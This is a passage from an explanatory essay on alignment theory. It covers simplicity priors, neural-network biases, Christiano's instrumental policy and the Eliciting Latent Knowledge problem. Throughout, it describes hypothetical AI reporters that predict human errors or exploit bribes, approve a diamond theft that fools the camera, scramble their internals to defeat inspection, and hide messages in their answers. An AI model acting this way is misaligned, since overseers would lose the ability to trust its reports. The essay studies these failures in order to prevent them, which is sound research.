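The same comparison works for circuits. If a circuit recognises each exceptional video by checking 40 of its bits, it needs about 40 gates per exception, or about 40,000 for a thousand exceptions. If predicting people's responses to money and threats took a million extra gates, it would give a smaller circuit only when there were more than about 25,000 exceptions. Storing the exceptions more efficiently would raise that number. A circuit prior therefore penalises modelling the labeller heavily, but can still favour it when there are enough exceptions.

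### The best predictor of human answers

In item 20 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that the best predictor of human answers includes people's errors, which he calls "regular, compactly describable, predictable". In the calculation, "compactly describable" means that a model of the errors is shorter than a list of them. He regards this conclusion about the best predictor as a fact about the environment, so it would hold for any kind of learner. He adds that a system that perfectly learned and perfectly maximised the rewards people assign would kill them.

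The calculation supports the claim about prediction when there are enough labels, but "enough" could mean enough to contain a thousand errors or a hundred million. The calculation also depends on the learner trying to account for every label. A commenter on the LessWrong dialogue accepts that searching all possible programs for the one that gets the most reward would be dangerous, but argues that actual training is different, partly because engineers often stop it early. A learner that stops early can leave the 1,000 errors unexplained and still match 99.9% of the labels, without needing a list of the errors or a model of the labeller.

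Another commenter, writing in the voice of the dialogue's pessimist, replies that the danger doesn't depend on perfect learning, because a system can learn to predict rating errors one kind at a time, long before it has a full model of the rater.

This is a serious objection to the contrast between programs and circuits, because a partial rule is simple by either measure. Suppose 600 of the 1,000 errors come from videos that offer money for a label, and that every such offer succeeded. Listing the other 400 errors takes about 5,090 bits, so a rule that covers the bribes saves about 6,300 bits. The rule can be written as "offers of money get the label", which is 29 characters, or 232 bits at eight bits each. In a circuit that already has one wire for "this is an apple" and another for "this offers money for the label 'apple'", the rule needs only one OR gate.

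These low complexity estimates assume that the learner can already read and recognise an offer, as a system trained on internet text can. The pessimist's advocate argues that such training makes rating errors easier to exploit.

If no training video contains a bribe, a strict search for the smallest circuit leaves out the partial rule, because even one extra gate makes the circuit larger without improving its fit. A rule about money also doesn't cover wax apples or flashing lights. A learner could add a separate rule for each trick, but 50 rules of 232 bits each come to 11,600 bits, and with enough rules a single description of the labeller may be shorter.

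### Penalising time alone

If penalising running time discourages a learner from modelling people, a designer might make the penalty as large as possible. In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, Hubinger objects that a strong enough penalty selects a lookup table that memorises the training inputs and their labels. The table fits the training data perfectly and answers very quickly, but it contains no model of apples or people and has no answer for a new video.

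A commenter on Hubinger's post replied that this depends on how one measures time. One measure is circuit depth, the number of gates a signal passes through in sequence. Looking up an entry in a table of a million entries takes a depth of about log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 20, while a rule that copies one bit of the input needs almost none. A depth penalty would favour the copying rule over the table if both fitted the data. Hubinger answered that realistic tasks need much deeper circuits than a table does. That seems right for recognising objects in videos.

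Time penalties can also distort rules that do generalise. Hubinger imagines a learner that models balls bouncing inside a box. During training, most balls collide only with their neighbours. The shortest program checks every pair of balls for a collision, while a faster one checks only neighbours. A time penalty can favour the faster program, which fits the training data but fails once the balls start to mix.

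The usual remedy is to penalise program length as well, but then someone has to choose the balance between the two penalties. Circuit size fixes the balance automatically, since the number of gates is also a kind of description length. As the training set grows, a lookup table needs more gates but a general rule does not, so the general rule eventually has the smaller circuit. Hubinger considers circuit size the best way to avoid choosing a balance, but sees no clear reason why the balance it sets would be the right one for safety.

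He raises another difficulty that also affects circuits. A trained system might itself search for a way to solve each problem. The quickest search looks for a method that is easy to find rather than the fastest method, and a method that is easy to find is likely to have a short description. A small circuit could therefore carry out a search that favours short programs, and Christiano's argument about circuits would no longer apply to the rule that the search found.

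Hubinger also gives reasons to think that a preference for speed can work. The human brain has a large memory but is slow at long sequences of steps, so it probably favours rules that are quick to apply. This fits Christiano's description of the example generator as working roughly like a brain. Hubinger doubts that we can learn much about safety from the comparison, because people's values may come from other built-in features of the brain.

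### Which rules neural networks favour

Engineers train a neural network by choosing a fixed size and adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how strongly its units affect one another, rather than by searching over programs or circuits of different sizes. A critic in an online discussion of these priors concluded that none of them applies to neural networks, since every setting of the weights takes the same time to run. Lucius argues informally for the opposite view in *Deep Learning is cheap Solomonoff induction?*. If a network can act roughly like a general-purpose computer with limited time, fitting it to data may be a crude approximation of Solomonoff's method.

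The critic is right about running time, but networks of fixed size can still favour some rules. If many settings of the weights compute one rule and few compute another, a random setting is more likely to compute the first.

In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), Valle-Pérez and colleagues set a small network's weights at random many times and recorded which function it computed each time. The network had seven yes-or-no inputs, two layers of 40 units and one yes-or-no output. They estimated each function's complexity with a measure based on file compression, which gives low scores to repetitive patterns of outputs. All the functions that came up often had low complexity. When they trained the network on different functions, it made more errors on the more complex ones.

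Mingard and colleagues review several lines of evidence for the same bias. For a perceptron, a network with a single unit, calculations show an exponential bias towards functions that give nearly all inputs the same answer, and such functions have small circuits. The bias weakens as the starting weights spread out, and the researchers prove that it disappears in an extreme case they call the fully chaotic limit, where every function is equally likely.

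These experiments show a bias towards simplicity, but they don't show whether it favours short programs or small circuits. With only seven inputs, every function has a fairly small circuit, and several measures of complexity gave similar patterns. To separate the two priors, an experiment would need a rule that has a short program but requires a very large circuit. Neither study tested whether a network learns about the objects being labelled or about the labellers.

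Hubinger discusses evidence against the idea that choosing the smallest network gives good results. As networks get larger, their performance on new data often improves, then worsens around the size at which they can just fit their training data, then improves again, a pattern called double descent. A commenter objected that these experiments mostly vary a network's width, which hardly changes how long it takes to run. Both points concern the size of the whole network, but a large network may compute a rule that a small circuit could also compute.

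*Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2025) connects training to circuit size more directly. Jacot studies residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to the previous layer's output. He defines a measure of network complexity based on how many connections could be removed without changing the output much, and proves that minimising it gives a circuit close to the smallest that fits the data. The proof covers functions that are hard to approximate, for which halving the error can require more than four times as many gates. From published error rates, Jacot estimates that language models are well within this range.

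"Nearly smallest" is a loose guarantee, because the circuit may be as large as the square of the smallest possible size. If the smallest circuit had 10,000 gates, the guarantee would allow 100 million, and a circuit that also models the labeller's motives could easily fit within that. Jacot also hasn't proved that ordinary training minimises his measure. But he does identify the tasks on which small circuits do worse than short programs, which are those whose running time greatly exceeds their description length. Simulating the labeller from the laws of physics is an extreme example.

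Musat proves a similar result for looped transformers, which apply the same layer repeatedly until they finish. A network's norm measures the overall size of its weights, and many training methods reduce it. Musat shows that as functions become more complex, the smallest norm a network needs to compute a function approaches a constant multiple of K/log₂K, where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for that function. Finding the looped transformer with the smallest norm would therefore be much like searching for a short program.

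The proof concerns the best possible weights, which training may never find. Musat also studied very large looped networks with random weights, and found that either almost none of them had small weights or almost none ever produced an output. He leaves open whether some other way of choosing weights would reproduce the program prior. He also cites a 2025 result by Mingard and others that links simpler, two-layer networks to another measure of circuit complexity, the size of a formula that joins AND conditions with ORs.

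Together, the proofs suggest that which kind of simplicity applies depends on whether a network can reuse its weights. A residual network has separate weights for each layer, so each extra step needs more weights, just as each extra step in a circuit needs more gates. A looped network can repeat a step with the same weights, as a program can repeat a step with the same code.

### One pass or many

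Most language models are transformers with a fixed number of layers. A transformer produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token takes one forward pass through the layers. The number of layers limits how many sequential steps a single pass can carry out, so no setting of the weights can represent a rule that needs far more steps in a single pass.

In an online exchange about simplicity priors, one participant made this objection to the claim that transformers favour short programs. The other replied that they meant a bounded simplicity prior, which favours short descriptions among rules that a computer can carry out with limited resources. A transformer with this prior could not simulate a labeller from the laws of physics, but it could learn a compact description of a labeller's habits.

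A model that writes out its reasoning can take many more steps, because each token it writes becomes part of the input for the next pass. A model with 100 layers that writes 10,000 tokens before answering could run up to 100 × 10,000 = 1 million layers in sequence, all with the same weights. Musat cites proofs that transformers can compute anything a computer program can if they can write as many intermediate tokens as they need. The proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them.

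*From SLT to AIT* aimed to go further and show that learning with such a transformer is nearly equivalent to learning with time-limited programs, but the proof was harder than expected and the post leaves the question open. It does prove a limit on errors for an idealised learner that starts with every setting of the weights equally likely and updates after each label. If some setting predicts the labels well, the learner's total loss exceeds that setting's loss by at most a small tolerance per example, plus the number of bits needed to specify the setting. Unlike many such results, this one holds even when the inputs change after training.

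The result gives only limited reassurance about bribes. It measures errors against the labels people supply, so if people take bribes, a learner that predicts the bribed labels has a lower loss. It also limits only the total loss, so if specifying a good setting takes 10,000 bits, the learner could get the first bribe video badly wrong and stay well within the limit.

Written reasoning weakens the circuit argument because a model can work out how a particular rater would respond without having a dedicated circuit for it. The model still needs some knowledge of people, but each extra step of reasoning uses more tokens, not more weights. Whether training discourages these extra steps depends on what the engineers penalise. *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* lists three possible penalties: on the total size of the network, on the average number of computations it performs, and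 on its depth as a circuit. The size penalty stays the same however long the model reasons. The computation penalty rises with every token, so it discourages long reasoning about the task as much as long reasoning about raters.

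## Honest answers versus predicted human answers

In 2021, Christiano restated his contrast for systems that answer questions. He imagined developers who train an AI both to make money and to answer questions such as "why did Alice just wire $1,000 into my bank account?" They write training answers only for questions that people can answer reliably, and hope that the AI will answer harder questions honestly too. For example, if it buys a stock because it predicts a merger, they want it to tell them about the merger.

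Christiano used the term "intended policy" for answering honestly to the best of the system's ability. The instrumental policy gives whatever answer will score well in training, usually the answer a person would give. The two policies give the same answers to questions that people can answer reliably. On harder questions, the instrumental policy may repeat a person's wrong guess even when the system has the information to correct it.

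After seven years of conversations with machine-learning researchers, Christiano had the impression that a large fraction of those who were optimistic about alignment were optimistic about generalisation, meaning they hoped that capable systems would learn the intended policy. They argue that a system that predicts mergers already represents them, so it may need only a simple translation into words.

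He gave two reasons for doubt. Predictable errors in the training answers would favour the instrumental policy, just as they favour a model of the labeller. A system that already predicts people as part of its work could also reuse that ability to answer questions, but it might have to develop the translation from scratch. A commenter added that a correct answer can take many forms, so a system that must match a person's exact wording needs a fairly good model of how people think. Christiano agreed that the basic method needed some clever change before honesty could plausibly score best.

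### The diamond in the vault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) turned the contrast between honest answers and predicted human answers into a thought experiment detailed enough to test remedies on paper. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Christiano founded, published the report.

In the thought experiment, a building called the SmartVault protects a diamond. It has a camera, and an AI system operates its many machines because people don't know how to. Part of the system, the predictor, takes the camera's footage so far and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out the actions whose video looks best.

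Some actions might swap the diamond for a fake or put a picture of it in front of the camera. The predicted video would look perfect, so the people judging it would approve the theft. But to predict that the camera will still show a diamond after such a theft, the predictor has to represent the tampering somewhere in its calculations. Latent knowledge is information like this that a model uses but doesn't output.

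The obvious remedy is to add a reporter, a second output that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The developers train it on scenarios in which a weak AI system runs the vault, so any tampering is easy to see and people can label every answer correctly. They then ask it about scenarios that nobody understands.

To work out what might go wrong, Christiano and his co-authors assume that the predictor and the person each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables linked by probabilities. The predictor's net might have a variable for what is at each point in space. The person's net might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". A direct translator finds the point that contains the diamond and reports the matching value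 in the person's net. A human simulator uses only the video and the actions to predict what a person who saw them would conclude.

In every training scenario, the two reporters give the same answers, so they get the same loss. After a theft that leaves no trace on camera, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes". If training produced the simulator, the system would go back to selecting actions that fool the camera.

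Assuming error-free labels favours the translator, because the simulator would fit the labels better if they contained any mistakes. The three authors mostly made this assumption because they saw plausible ways to remove every error from the training set and thought the problem was hard enough without them.

The human simulator differs slightly from the instrumental policy, which would predict a bribed answer. A bribe changes what a person types but not what they believe about the pedestal, so a reporter that simulates only the person's beliefs would still answer correctly. In this respect the simulator is more like an example generator with human perception, which is also unaffected by bribes but mistakes a wax apple for a real one. A hacking input would mislead the simulator only if its model of human reasoning includes the weakness that the input exploits, so the vault mainly tests deception.

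### One counterexample is enough

Christiano and colleagues test each remedy in a game between two roles. A builder proposes a training method. A breaker describes a situation in which the method might fail, and a bad reporter that training could produce there. The builder may reply that the situation is inconsistent or that training would produce the honest reporter instead. If neither reply holds, the proposal fails, however unlikely the breaker's scenario is.

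The breaker must describe a case in which the model can understand the question, its answer is plainly wrong, and its successful predictions depend on the right answer. Quickly swapping the diamond for a fake qualifies, but replacing its atoms one at a time over many years does not, because people could disagree about whether it was still the same diamond.

The paper gives two main reasons for insisting on the worst case. A method that works for human-level AI might fail soon afterwards, before researchers have time to find another. Researchers can also rule out many methods by theoretical argument in the time it would take to test one experimentally.

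A counterexample shows that a training method doesn't guarantee honesty, but not how often the method would fail in practice, because nobody has to estimate how likely the breaker's situation is. If the builder won every round, that would only mean nobody had thought of a failure yet. The game also relies on the players' judgement about what a model "knows", because it has no formal definition of the term, so it is limited to cases that seem clear.

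The Bayes nets are another simplification. The paper accepts that a real network would mix many kinds of reasoning, including rough rules and correlations. It argues that a method that works for messy networks has no obvious reason to fail for a neat one, and that messiness probably makes honesty harder to train. This is a reasonable case for starting with simple examples, but the paper gives no experimental evidence that real networks produce the same failures.

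*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* considers richer training data, including labels from people with AI assistants, and concludes that data alone can't rule out a reporter that simulates the best-informed labeller available. The remaining option is to penalise the reporter itself. If two reporters fit the data equally well, training should then select the one with the lower penalty.

### Penalising length

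A penalty on length might favour a direct translator over a human simulator, because the translator only has to specify where each human concept appears in the predictor, while the simulator has to contain a person's whole model of the world.

The breaker replies by making the predictor bigger. Suppose the simulator takes 10 million bits because it has to describe a person's model, while the translator takes one bit for every 100 bits in the predictor. With a predictor of 100 million bits, the translator takes one million bits and is shorter than the simulator. With a predictor of 10 billion bits, the translator takes 100 million bits and is longer than the simulator, which still takes 10 million.

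One of the report's examples is a reporter that counts the people in a room. If the predictor represents solid objects, translating its representation into a count of people may take few steps. If it represents molecules, atoms or fields, the translation takes more and more steps. Limiting the reporter to this one question doesn't help in the worst case, because the translation for a single question can also grow without an obvious limit. The authors admit that the example is unrealistic and that physical reality has only finite complexity. They worry more about a predictor whose concepts don't correspond to anything people would recognise.

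A reader objected that the simulator would grow too. In the harder versions of the problem, it has to imitate people who have learned as much as possible from AI assistants, and a bigger computing budget allows more learning. Christiano agreed that this was partly right, but he suspected there might be a fixed limit to the complexity of the best theory people could reach by doing science. He also expected the assistants to share most of their parameters with the predictor, so the simulator might not need to add much to the predictor.

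The length argument therefore depends on how a real predictor represents the world. If its concepts are close to human ones, the translator is short and the penalty works. The authors thought that large language models might reason mostly in human concepts, but that some of their reasoning might have no short explanation.

### Penalising computation

A program that simulates a person is slow to run as well as long. Even to answer one simple question, the simulator has to work through the whole video as a person would, while the translator may only have to look up the answer.

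Looking up the answer can also take a lot of computation. If the predictor has 10¹³ variables, almost any answer may depend on a large number of them. However, the translator has an advantage that it would not have under a length penalty, because the predictor has already drawn the difficult conclusions. To answer equally well, a simulator has to draw them again within the person's model.

A reader asked why this reuse wouldn't shorten the translator by just as much. Christiano answered that the saving in length is at most the length of the person's model, which doesn't depend on the size of the predictor. The saving in time can be as large as all the computation spent reasoning with that model, and that computation grows as computers get bigger.

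Suppose the simulator takes 10⁹ steps to reason with the person's model, and the translator takes 10¹⁰ steps to translate. The developers then use a larger predictor and harder training questions. The simulator now needs 10¹⁴ steps to answer them, and the translator needs 10¹². The translator is now 100 times faster, although the description of the person has not become longer.

The counterexample is that the training questions may be too easy. If a modest, fixed amount of reasoning answers all of them, the simulator's computation stays constant while the translator's grows with the predictor. Harder questions help only if the translator can answer them and a simulator that uses little computation can't. An encrypted message, for instance, might be too hard for both. Translation also has to be a more efficient way to save time than any shortcut that would speed up the simulator. Christiano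 and his co-authors considered this counterexample much less conclusive than the others, because they couldn't rule out a cleverly designed dataset that gives the translator a large enough advantage.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also considers penalising the reporter according to how much of the predictor's calculation it reads. Suppose a robber takes the diamond and leaves a fake screen in front of the camera, and the screen rips an hour later. The translator, which answers honestly, can report that the diamond is gone as soon as the predictor has worked out the theft. The simulator, which predicts what a person would answer, has to wait until the predictor has worked out whether the screen will rip, because that determines what the person will believe, so it receives a larger penalty.

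A more careful robber reverses the advantage by first rigging the camera to always show the diamond, then taking the diamond only if nobody can detect the theft. Once the predictor has inferred the rigging, a reporter can establish that a person will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the robber will take it. A reporter can therefore save time by answering "yes" as soon as it can establish either that the diamond will be safe or that a person will think so.

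### Checking answers against one another

The penalties so far treat each question separately. People could also compare a reporter's answers across many scenarios. For example, tampering might be obvious in one scenario and invisible in another with nearly identical actions and footage. A reporter that mentions tampering only where a person could see it would look suspicious.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" compares checking a reporter's answers for consistency to a result in complexity theory about a weak verifier who questions powerful provers. If the verifier questions two provers who can't communicate, it can check a much broader class of claims than it could with one. Each prover's answers have to fit the same story without either knowing what the other was asked, which can be extremely hard unless the story is true. Similarly, if a reporter has no information about which other scenarios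 people will check, honesty might be the easiest way for it to stay consistent.

Their counterexample is a reporter that works out which answers would look consistent to a person. They suspect that such answers always exist, since otherwise consistency alone would establish the truth. Finding them might also take little computation, because the checks depend mostly on the person's model and not on the size of the predictor. They say this argument is far from conclusive.

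Researchers who built on the report combined consistency checks with a preference for small circuits and called the combination the consistent circuit prior. They expected the checks to help only a little, because a reporter could imitate people on the questions people can answer and use a simple, consistent but false account of the world for the rest. The simulator would at least need some extra gates to produce the false account.

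They then gave reporters credit for depending on the details of the predictor. A translator is like a dictionary for one language, so it stops working if someone replaces the predictor with a simpler one. A human simulator needs very little from the predictor, apart from any model of people that it can borrow. The score is

(gates in the reporter) − (gates in the smallest predictor with which it still answers correctly),

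and the lower score wins. For example, take a predictor of 12 million gates, of which 2 million model people, a translator of 13 million gates and a simulator of 5 million. On circuit size alone, the simulator wins easily. The translator needs the whole predictor, so it scores 13 − 12 = 1 million. The simulator needs only the model of people, so it scores 5 − 2 = 3 million and loses. But a translator of 20 million gates would score 8 million, and the simulator would win again.

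The original report had proposed a similar credit and found a way around it. A simulator could check whether the predictor was the expected one and give nonsense answers if it wasn't, so that it too would work with only one predictor. Under the new score, each gate that the simulator compares with a stored copy adds one gate to the reporter and one to the smallest acceptable predictor, so the check doesn't improve the simulator's score. A check that constrained many gates by examining only a few would still help the simulator somewhat. The proposers thought such a check would be hard to construct but couldn't rule it out.

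The score also reduces the lookup-table problem, because a reporter loses credit for memorising facts it could have read from the predictor. But the formula is idealised, and its proposers did not work out how to apply it in training, where finding the smallest predictor that suits a given reporter would itself be a difficult search.

### Scrambled simulators and hidden messages

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited other people to propose remedies. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, with 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. A prize meant that a proposal overcame every counterexample already published, though ARC may have found a new one.

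Some entrants suggested looking inside the reporter for a model of a person. An inspector could try to adapt the reporter to predict other human behaviour, such as how uncertain people are, and penalise it if this proved easy. The counterexample is an obfuscated human simulator, whose calculations are so scrambled that nobody can easily reuse any part of them. In the earlier example, scrambling could add 3 million gates to the simulator, bringing it to 8 million, which is still fewer than the translator's 13 million. Failing to find a model of a person inside a reporter therefore doesn't prove that the reporter translates.

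Other entrants pointed out that a human simulator gives the same answers for any two scenarios that look the same on camera, while a translator distinguishes them. They proposed rewarding reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. But a reporter could use that state as a source of random numbers to choose among stories that a person would find believable.

A stronger version rewards the reporter only if a second AI system can use its answers, for example to reconstruct the predictor's internal state. Random stories would help little with that. But the reporter could hide a message for the second system in its choice of words. If it could give only short, fixed answers, it could hide the message in facts that people can't check, such as events on the far side of the moon. ARC considered the fixed-answer version good enough for prizes, because defeating it required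 an additional pessimistic assumption about how efficiently a reporter could encode messages in believable stories.

Another group of proposals came closest to ordinary optimism about generalisation. Developers would train a series of gradually more capable predictors, each with a reporter adapted from the previous one. For the first, small predictor, the simplest reporter may be a translator. From then on, slightly updating the translator might always be simpler than replacing it with a human simulator, in which case the reporter would stay honest.

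ARC's counterexample uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. A predictor might start by tracking individual cells and later track gliders, patterns that travel across the grid. Even if the predictor changes methods gradually, the translator needs a complete second dictionary as soon as gliders affect the predictions at all. If that dictionary is longer than a model of a person, simulating people is simpler than translating wherever the predictor uses gliders. The reporter would then be honest about some things and not others, depending on how the predictor represents them.

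Most of these counterexamples assume that simulating a person is much simpler and faster than translating. ARC described situations in which this would be true, but did not measure the complexity or speed of either in a real network. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites a relevant 2022 study by Burns and others, which found directions in language models' internal activations that carry information about whether a statement is true. The study did not use labels for the models' internal states. If a single direction were enough to tell whether a statement is true, the translator would be very short. But researchers can confirm such a direction only on statements whose truth they already know, and on those statements a direction that tracked informed human belief would give the same results.

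### How likely is honest generalisation?

In the report on latent knowledge, Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that some method could solve the problem in the worst case, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year. The range of 25% to 75% mentioned earlier is instead his estimate of how likely good generalisation is in practice.

Christiano based the middle of this range partly on a comparison with animal breeding. He thought that breeding animals to be helpful was plausible but challenging, and considered this one of the best available guides to training AI systems. He and MIRI both found it implausible that a helpful disposition would generalise indefinitely without becoming distorted. Christiano was more hopeful about a series of short steps, in which each system stays helpful while becoming moderately smarter and then helps with the next round of training.

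These figures are personal judgements, and he acknowledged that they would be hard to check. In the same discussion he said that developers can't train directly for the good kind of generalisation or even evaluate which techniques produce it, since a system that has generalised badly may look good for a long time.

Christiano reported that many alignment researchers were very sceptical of training a system on easy questions and hoping for honest answers to hard ones. One basis for such scepticism is Yudkowsky's argument that the best predictor of human answers also predicts their errors. Christiano said he disagreed with the sceptics mainly about method. He wanted to find the simplest case in which a problem is hard before concluding that it is hard.

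*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve*, an introductory post, argues that the human simulator fails because it reasons for itself, from the video alone, instead of reading the answer from the predictor. On this view, it isn't trying to look good to people. Training on questions that people can answer gives it roughly human ability, so it can't answer harder ones even if its objective is to answer correctly. The human simulator is then one of a large class of reporters that reason for themselves, some of which may use non-human concepts.

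The post supports this with a simpler case that has no predictor. If people trained a system on questions with perfectly correct answers, the rule "work out the answer" would be at least as simple as "predict what people think", because predicting what people think also requires the ability to reason as they do. The post accepts that imperfect answers make the system more likely to learn to predict people.

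This reading fits the report's description of the simulator as a reporter that reasons within the person's model. It also explains why rewarding an honest objective wouldn't be enough, since a sincere reporter that looks only at the video would still miss the theft. It fits the instrumental policy less well, because a system that gives the answer people want while calculating the true answer for other purposes can already be honest. Making that system honest requires changing its reason for choosing answers, whereas a reporter that relies on its own reasoning needs better access to the predictor.

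### Explaining networks

The summary *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* describes the report on latent knowledge as a survey of approaches that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since moved away from. ARC later described its work as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability, which studies the calculations inside a network, with formal verification, which proves that a system meets a specification.

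In 2026, Christiano became ARC's executive director again and set out its plan in *Returning to ARC*. ARC wants to find mechanistic explanations of how a trained network produces its behaviour, use them to predict how the network will generalise, and use those predictions to define a better training objective. For example, an explanation might show that a model gives accurate answers only when it represents itself as being in training, which would let researchers predict the inaccurate answers before the model gives them.

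Christiano illustrates the gap in current understanding with GPT-5.6, a language model from OpenAI. People can run the model many times to measure how often it solves a type of maths problem, but nobody can derive that rate by analysing how the model works. In mathematics and physics, by contrast, people have usually managed to explain surprising results, such as billiard balls gathering on one side of a simulated table.

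The plan depends on two claims. The first is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, which Christiano thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour, so that a training procedure could search for explanations as it now searches for weights. He gives the second claim less than even odds. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. If the plan is going to fail, he sees a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

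He also estimates a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He told a reader that "break down" means developers could no longer get competitive work from a system without it taking over. This estimate therefore does not update his range for good generalisation. He returns to the worry behind the instrumental policy, which is that penalising bad behaviour could produce models that still seek reward but try harder to avoid the penalty. He thinks recent evidence has made this more likely.

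Researchers still use the question that the 2021 report posed. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* draws on the distinction between the direct translator and the human simulator, and trains a language model on judgements of varying quality in the hope that it can respond to an ideal evaluator in deployment. The Alignment Research Center had discussed a similar idea among the prize entries. It warned that if developers ask for a level of quality that no real evaluator supplied, the model may answer according to whatever process would most plausibly have produced such a label, including an accident. In an August 2026 post on automating alignment research, Anthropic listed eliciting latent knowledge among the tasks that are hard to supervise, and chose to work on failures with public benchmarks instead.

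## Changing the labels or modelling the labeller

Christiano thought that training on human answers needed a clever change before honesty could plausibly score best. In May 2021 he had sketched one that alters both the training procedure and the labels. Other proposals involve having people judge explanations of the data, or inferring what labellers believed when they gave their ratings.

### Making honest answers cheaper

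Christiano imagined a network that takes in video from the past few days and answers questions about what will happen next, such as whether Alice will take the train home tonight. If the network can predict that someone will blackmail Alice tomorrow, an honest network mentions the blackmail when asked, while one with the instrumental policy leaves it out if the labellers would have missed it.

Honest answering and the instrumental policy need the same model of the world, which takes a trillion bits in Christiano's illustration. The instrumental policy needs another 1,000 bits to locate the labeller's answer within the model. Honest answering needs another 10,000 for the rules that translate the model into natural language. A preference for short descriptions therefore favours the instrumental policy by 9,000 bits.

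But much of the translation is redundant, because the world model already contains people who speak the language. Christiano proposes specifying the language first and using it to shorten the description of the people. The network has two outputs, or heads: an honest head, and an imitating head that predicts what a person would answer. An idealised procedure fills in the network in two stages. The first fixes both heads and half of the world model, leaving out how people answer questions. The second draws the rest at random, repeatedly, until the two heads agree on a set of questions that people answer reliably.

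The agreement test saves bits because it rules out most models of people. If one model in 1,024 passes a test, picking out a particular model among those that pass takes 10 fewer bits. Christiano supposes that only one in 2¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ models of people would use language as the honest head does, so agreement saves 10,000 bits. The total is then

(N/2 + 11,000) + (N/2 − 10,000) = N + 1,000,

which is the same as for the instrumental policy alone. The honest head has paid for itself, but it can't do better than that. A network could always make the heads agree by copying one into the other, so the saving can't exceed the cost of the honest head.

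### Two kinds of labels

Something else has to make the network favour honesty. Adding carefully checked examples of blackmail isn't enough, because the network might learn to predict the checking process.

Christiano therefore proposed combining two labelling processes. In the simple process, a person answers the question. In the complex process, people also consult recordings, other witnesses and AI assistants. A small dataset contains only questions that the simple process gets right. A large dataset adds some cases, perhaps a tenth as many, in which the complex process has revealed an error in the simple one. The two heads have to agree on the small dataset, but the head that gives the answers has to fit the large one.

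Suppose that predicting the simple process takes 1,000 bits, predicting the complex process takes 2,000, and honest answering still takes 10,000. The main combinations then cost:

| Head that gives the answers | Second head | Bits beyond the world model |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Predicts the simple process | 11,000 − 10,000 = 1,000 |
| Honest | Predicts the complex process | 12,000 − 10,000 = 2,000 |
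| Predicts the complex process | Predicts the complex process | 2,000 |
| Predicts the simple process | Any | Does not fit the large dataset |

The combination that fits with the fewest bits has an honest head giving the answers. The main danger is a network that answers by predicting the complex process and uses the simple process for its second head. This network takes at least 2,000 bits before any saving, so it needs more bits than the honest combination as long as agreement between the two processes saves less than 1,000 bits. Christiano thought this plausible because the two processes usually give the same answer, but he called the whole set of assumptions somewhat heroic.

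The calculation also needs labels that never contradict the honest answer. Perfect labels seem impossible, so Christiano aimed for labels that aren't wrong in any way the network can detect. If a labeller overlooks a chair hidden behind a table and the network has no information about the chair either, the mistake does no harm.

Christiano suggested training on comparisons instead of example answers. The network produces two answers, and people record a preference only when they are confident that one is clearly worse. An honest answer is then penalised only if people confidently reject it. Developers could also ask the network to explain why a label might be wrong, and could avoid collecting data where a strong adversary is trying to mislead the labellers. He expected most of these details to change or be dropped.

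### How the agreement test fails

Hubinger worked on the proposal with Christiano and described its problems in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*. He also asks whether the honest head needs help, since it might reuse what the world model contains about human language. That could work unless the model represents people as individual neurons, which would make it hard to extract the meaning of a sentence. If the model instead includes a person's way of turning facts into words, reusing it may also reproduce the person's mistakes.

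The method puts the description of people in the second stage and everything else in the first, but training may favour a more even division. For example, if training penalises the sum of the squared weights, splitting a weight of 1 into two halves lowers the penalty from 1 to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If training penalises the sum of the absolute values, the penalty stays at 1 and the problem disappears. Hubinger suggests using networks that can grow during training, with a penalty proportional to their size.

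A network's heads might also be designed to match only if the world model is logically consistent, which would shorten the description of the whole world, including the people in it. An honest network could require both consistency and agreement, but the savings may overlap. For example, if consistency already settles 3,000 of the 10,000 bits about language, agreement saves only 7,000 more, and the honest head is 3,000 bits short. Hubinger thinks applying several tests in sequence might help, because the earlier tests could then shorten the description of the honest head.

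The overlap is worst when the network uses the test to learn the training data. It could require the world model to predict one half of each training video from the other half. That requirement might determine most of the model, including how people talk, and leave almost nothing for the honest head to save. Hubinger thinks this is probably the most damaging attack on the original version.

Hubinger's patch is to check for agreement on every possible input instead of only the training data. But people answer some questions wrongly, so the test has to exempt questions they couldn't be expected to understand. A network can then satisfy the test by modelling people as understanding nothing, which he calls the "rocks for brains" problem. Every question becomes exempt, so the test always passes and saves no bits. He considers this basically fatal to the patched version. One possible repair is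 to limit the test to basic facts about the world, if someone can define these without referring to a model of people.

The network could also model people who avoid complicated situations. For instance, if they never choose to live for a million years, the model needn't describe what they would do at that age. Christiano had suggested preventing training from changing the world model merely to make agreement easier. Hubinger's version gives the honest network a factor-of-two advantage, which he says may not be enough.

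A commenter raised a problem that would remain even if the bit-counting worked. Which of several honest answers is most useful depends on what the person asking cares about, so an honest head that chooses well may have to do something close to predicting that person. It is also unclear which version of the person to predict, because Alice's answers could reflect blackmail, fear, mild anxiety or slight distraction.

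Christiano replied that the heads needn't match word for word, and that people could get the facts from the honest head first and then debate which answer is best. That seems reasonable when the facts can be separated out, as with blackmail. It helps less with a question like "how should I design a chair?", where the commenter doubted that anyone could label answers confidently.

### Letting people judge the explanation

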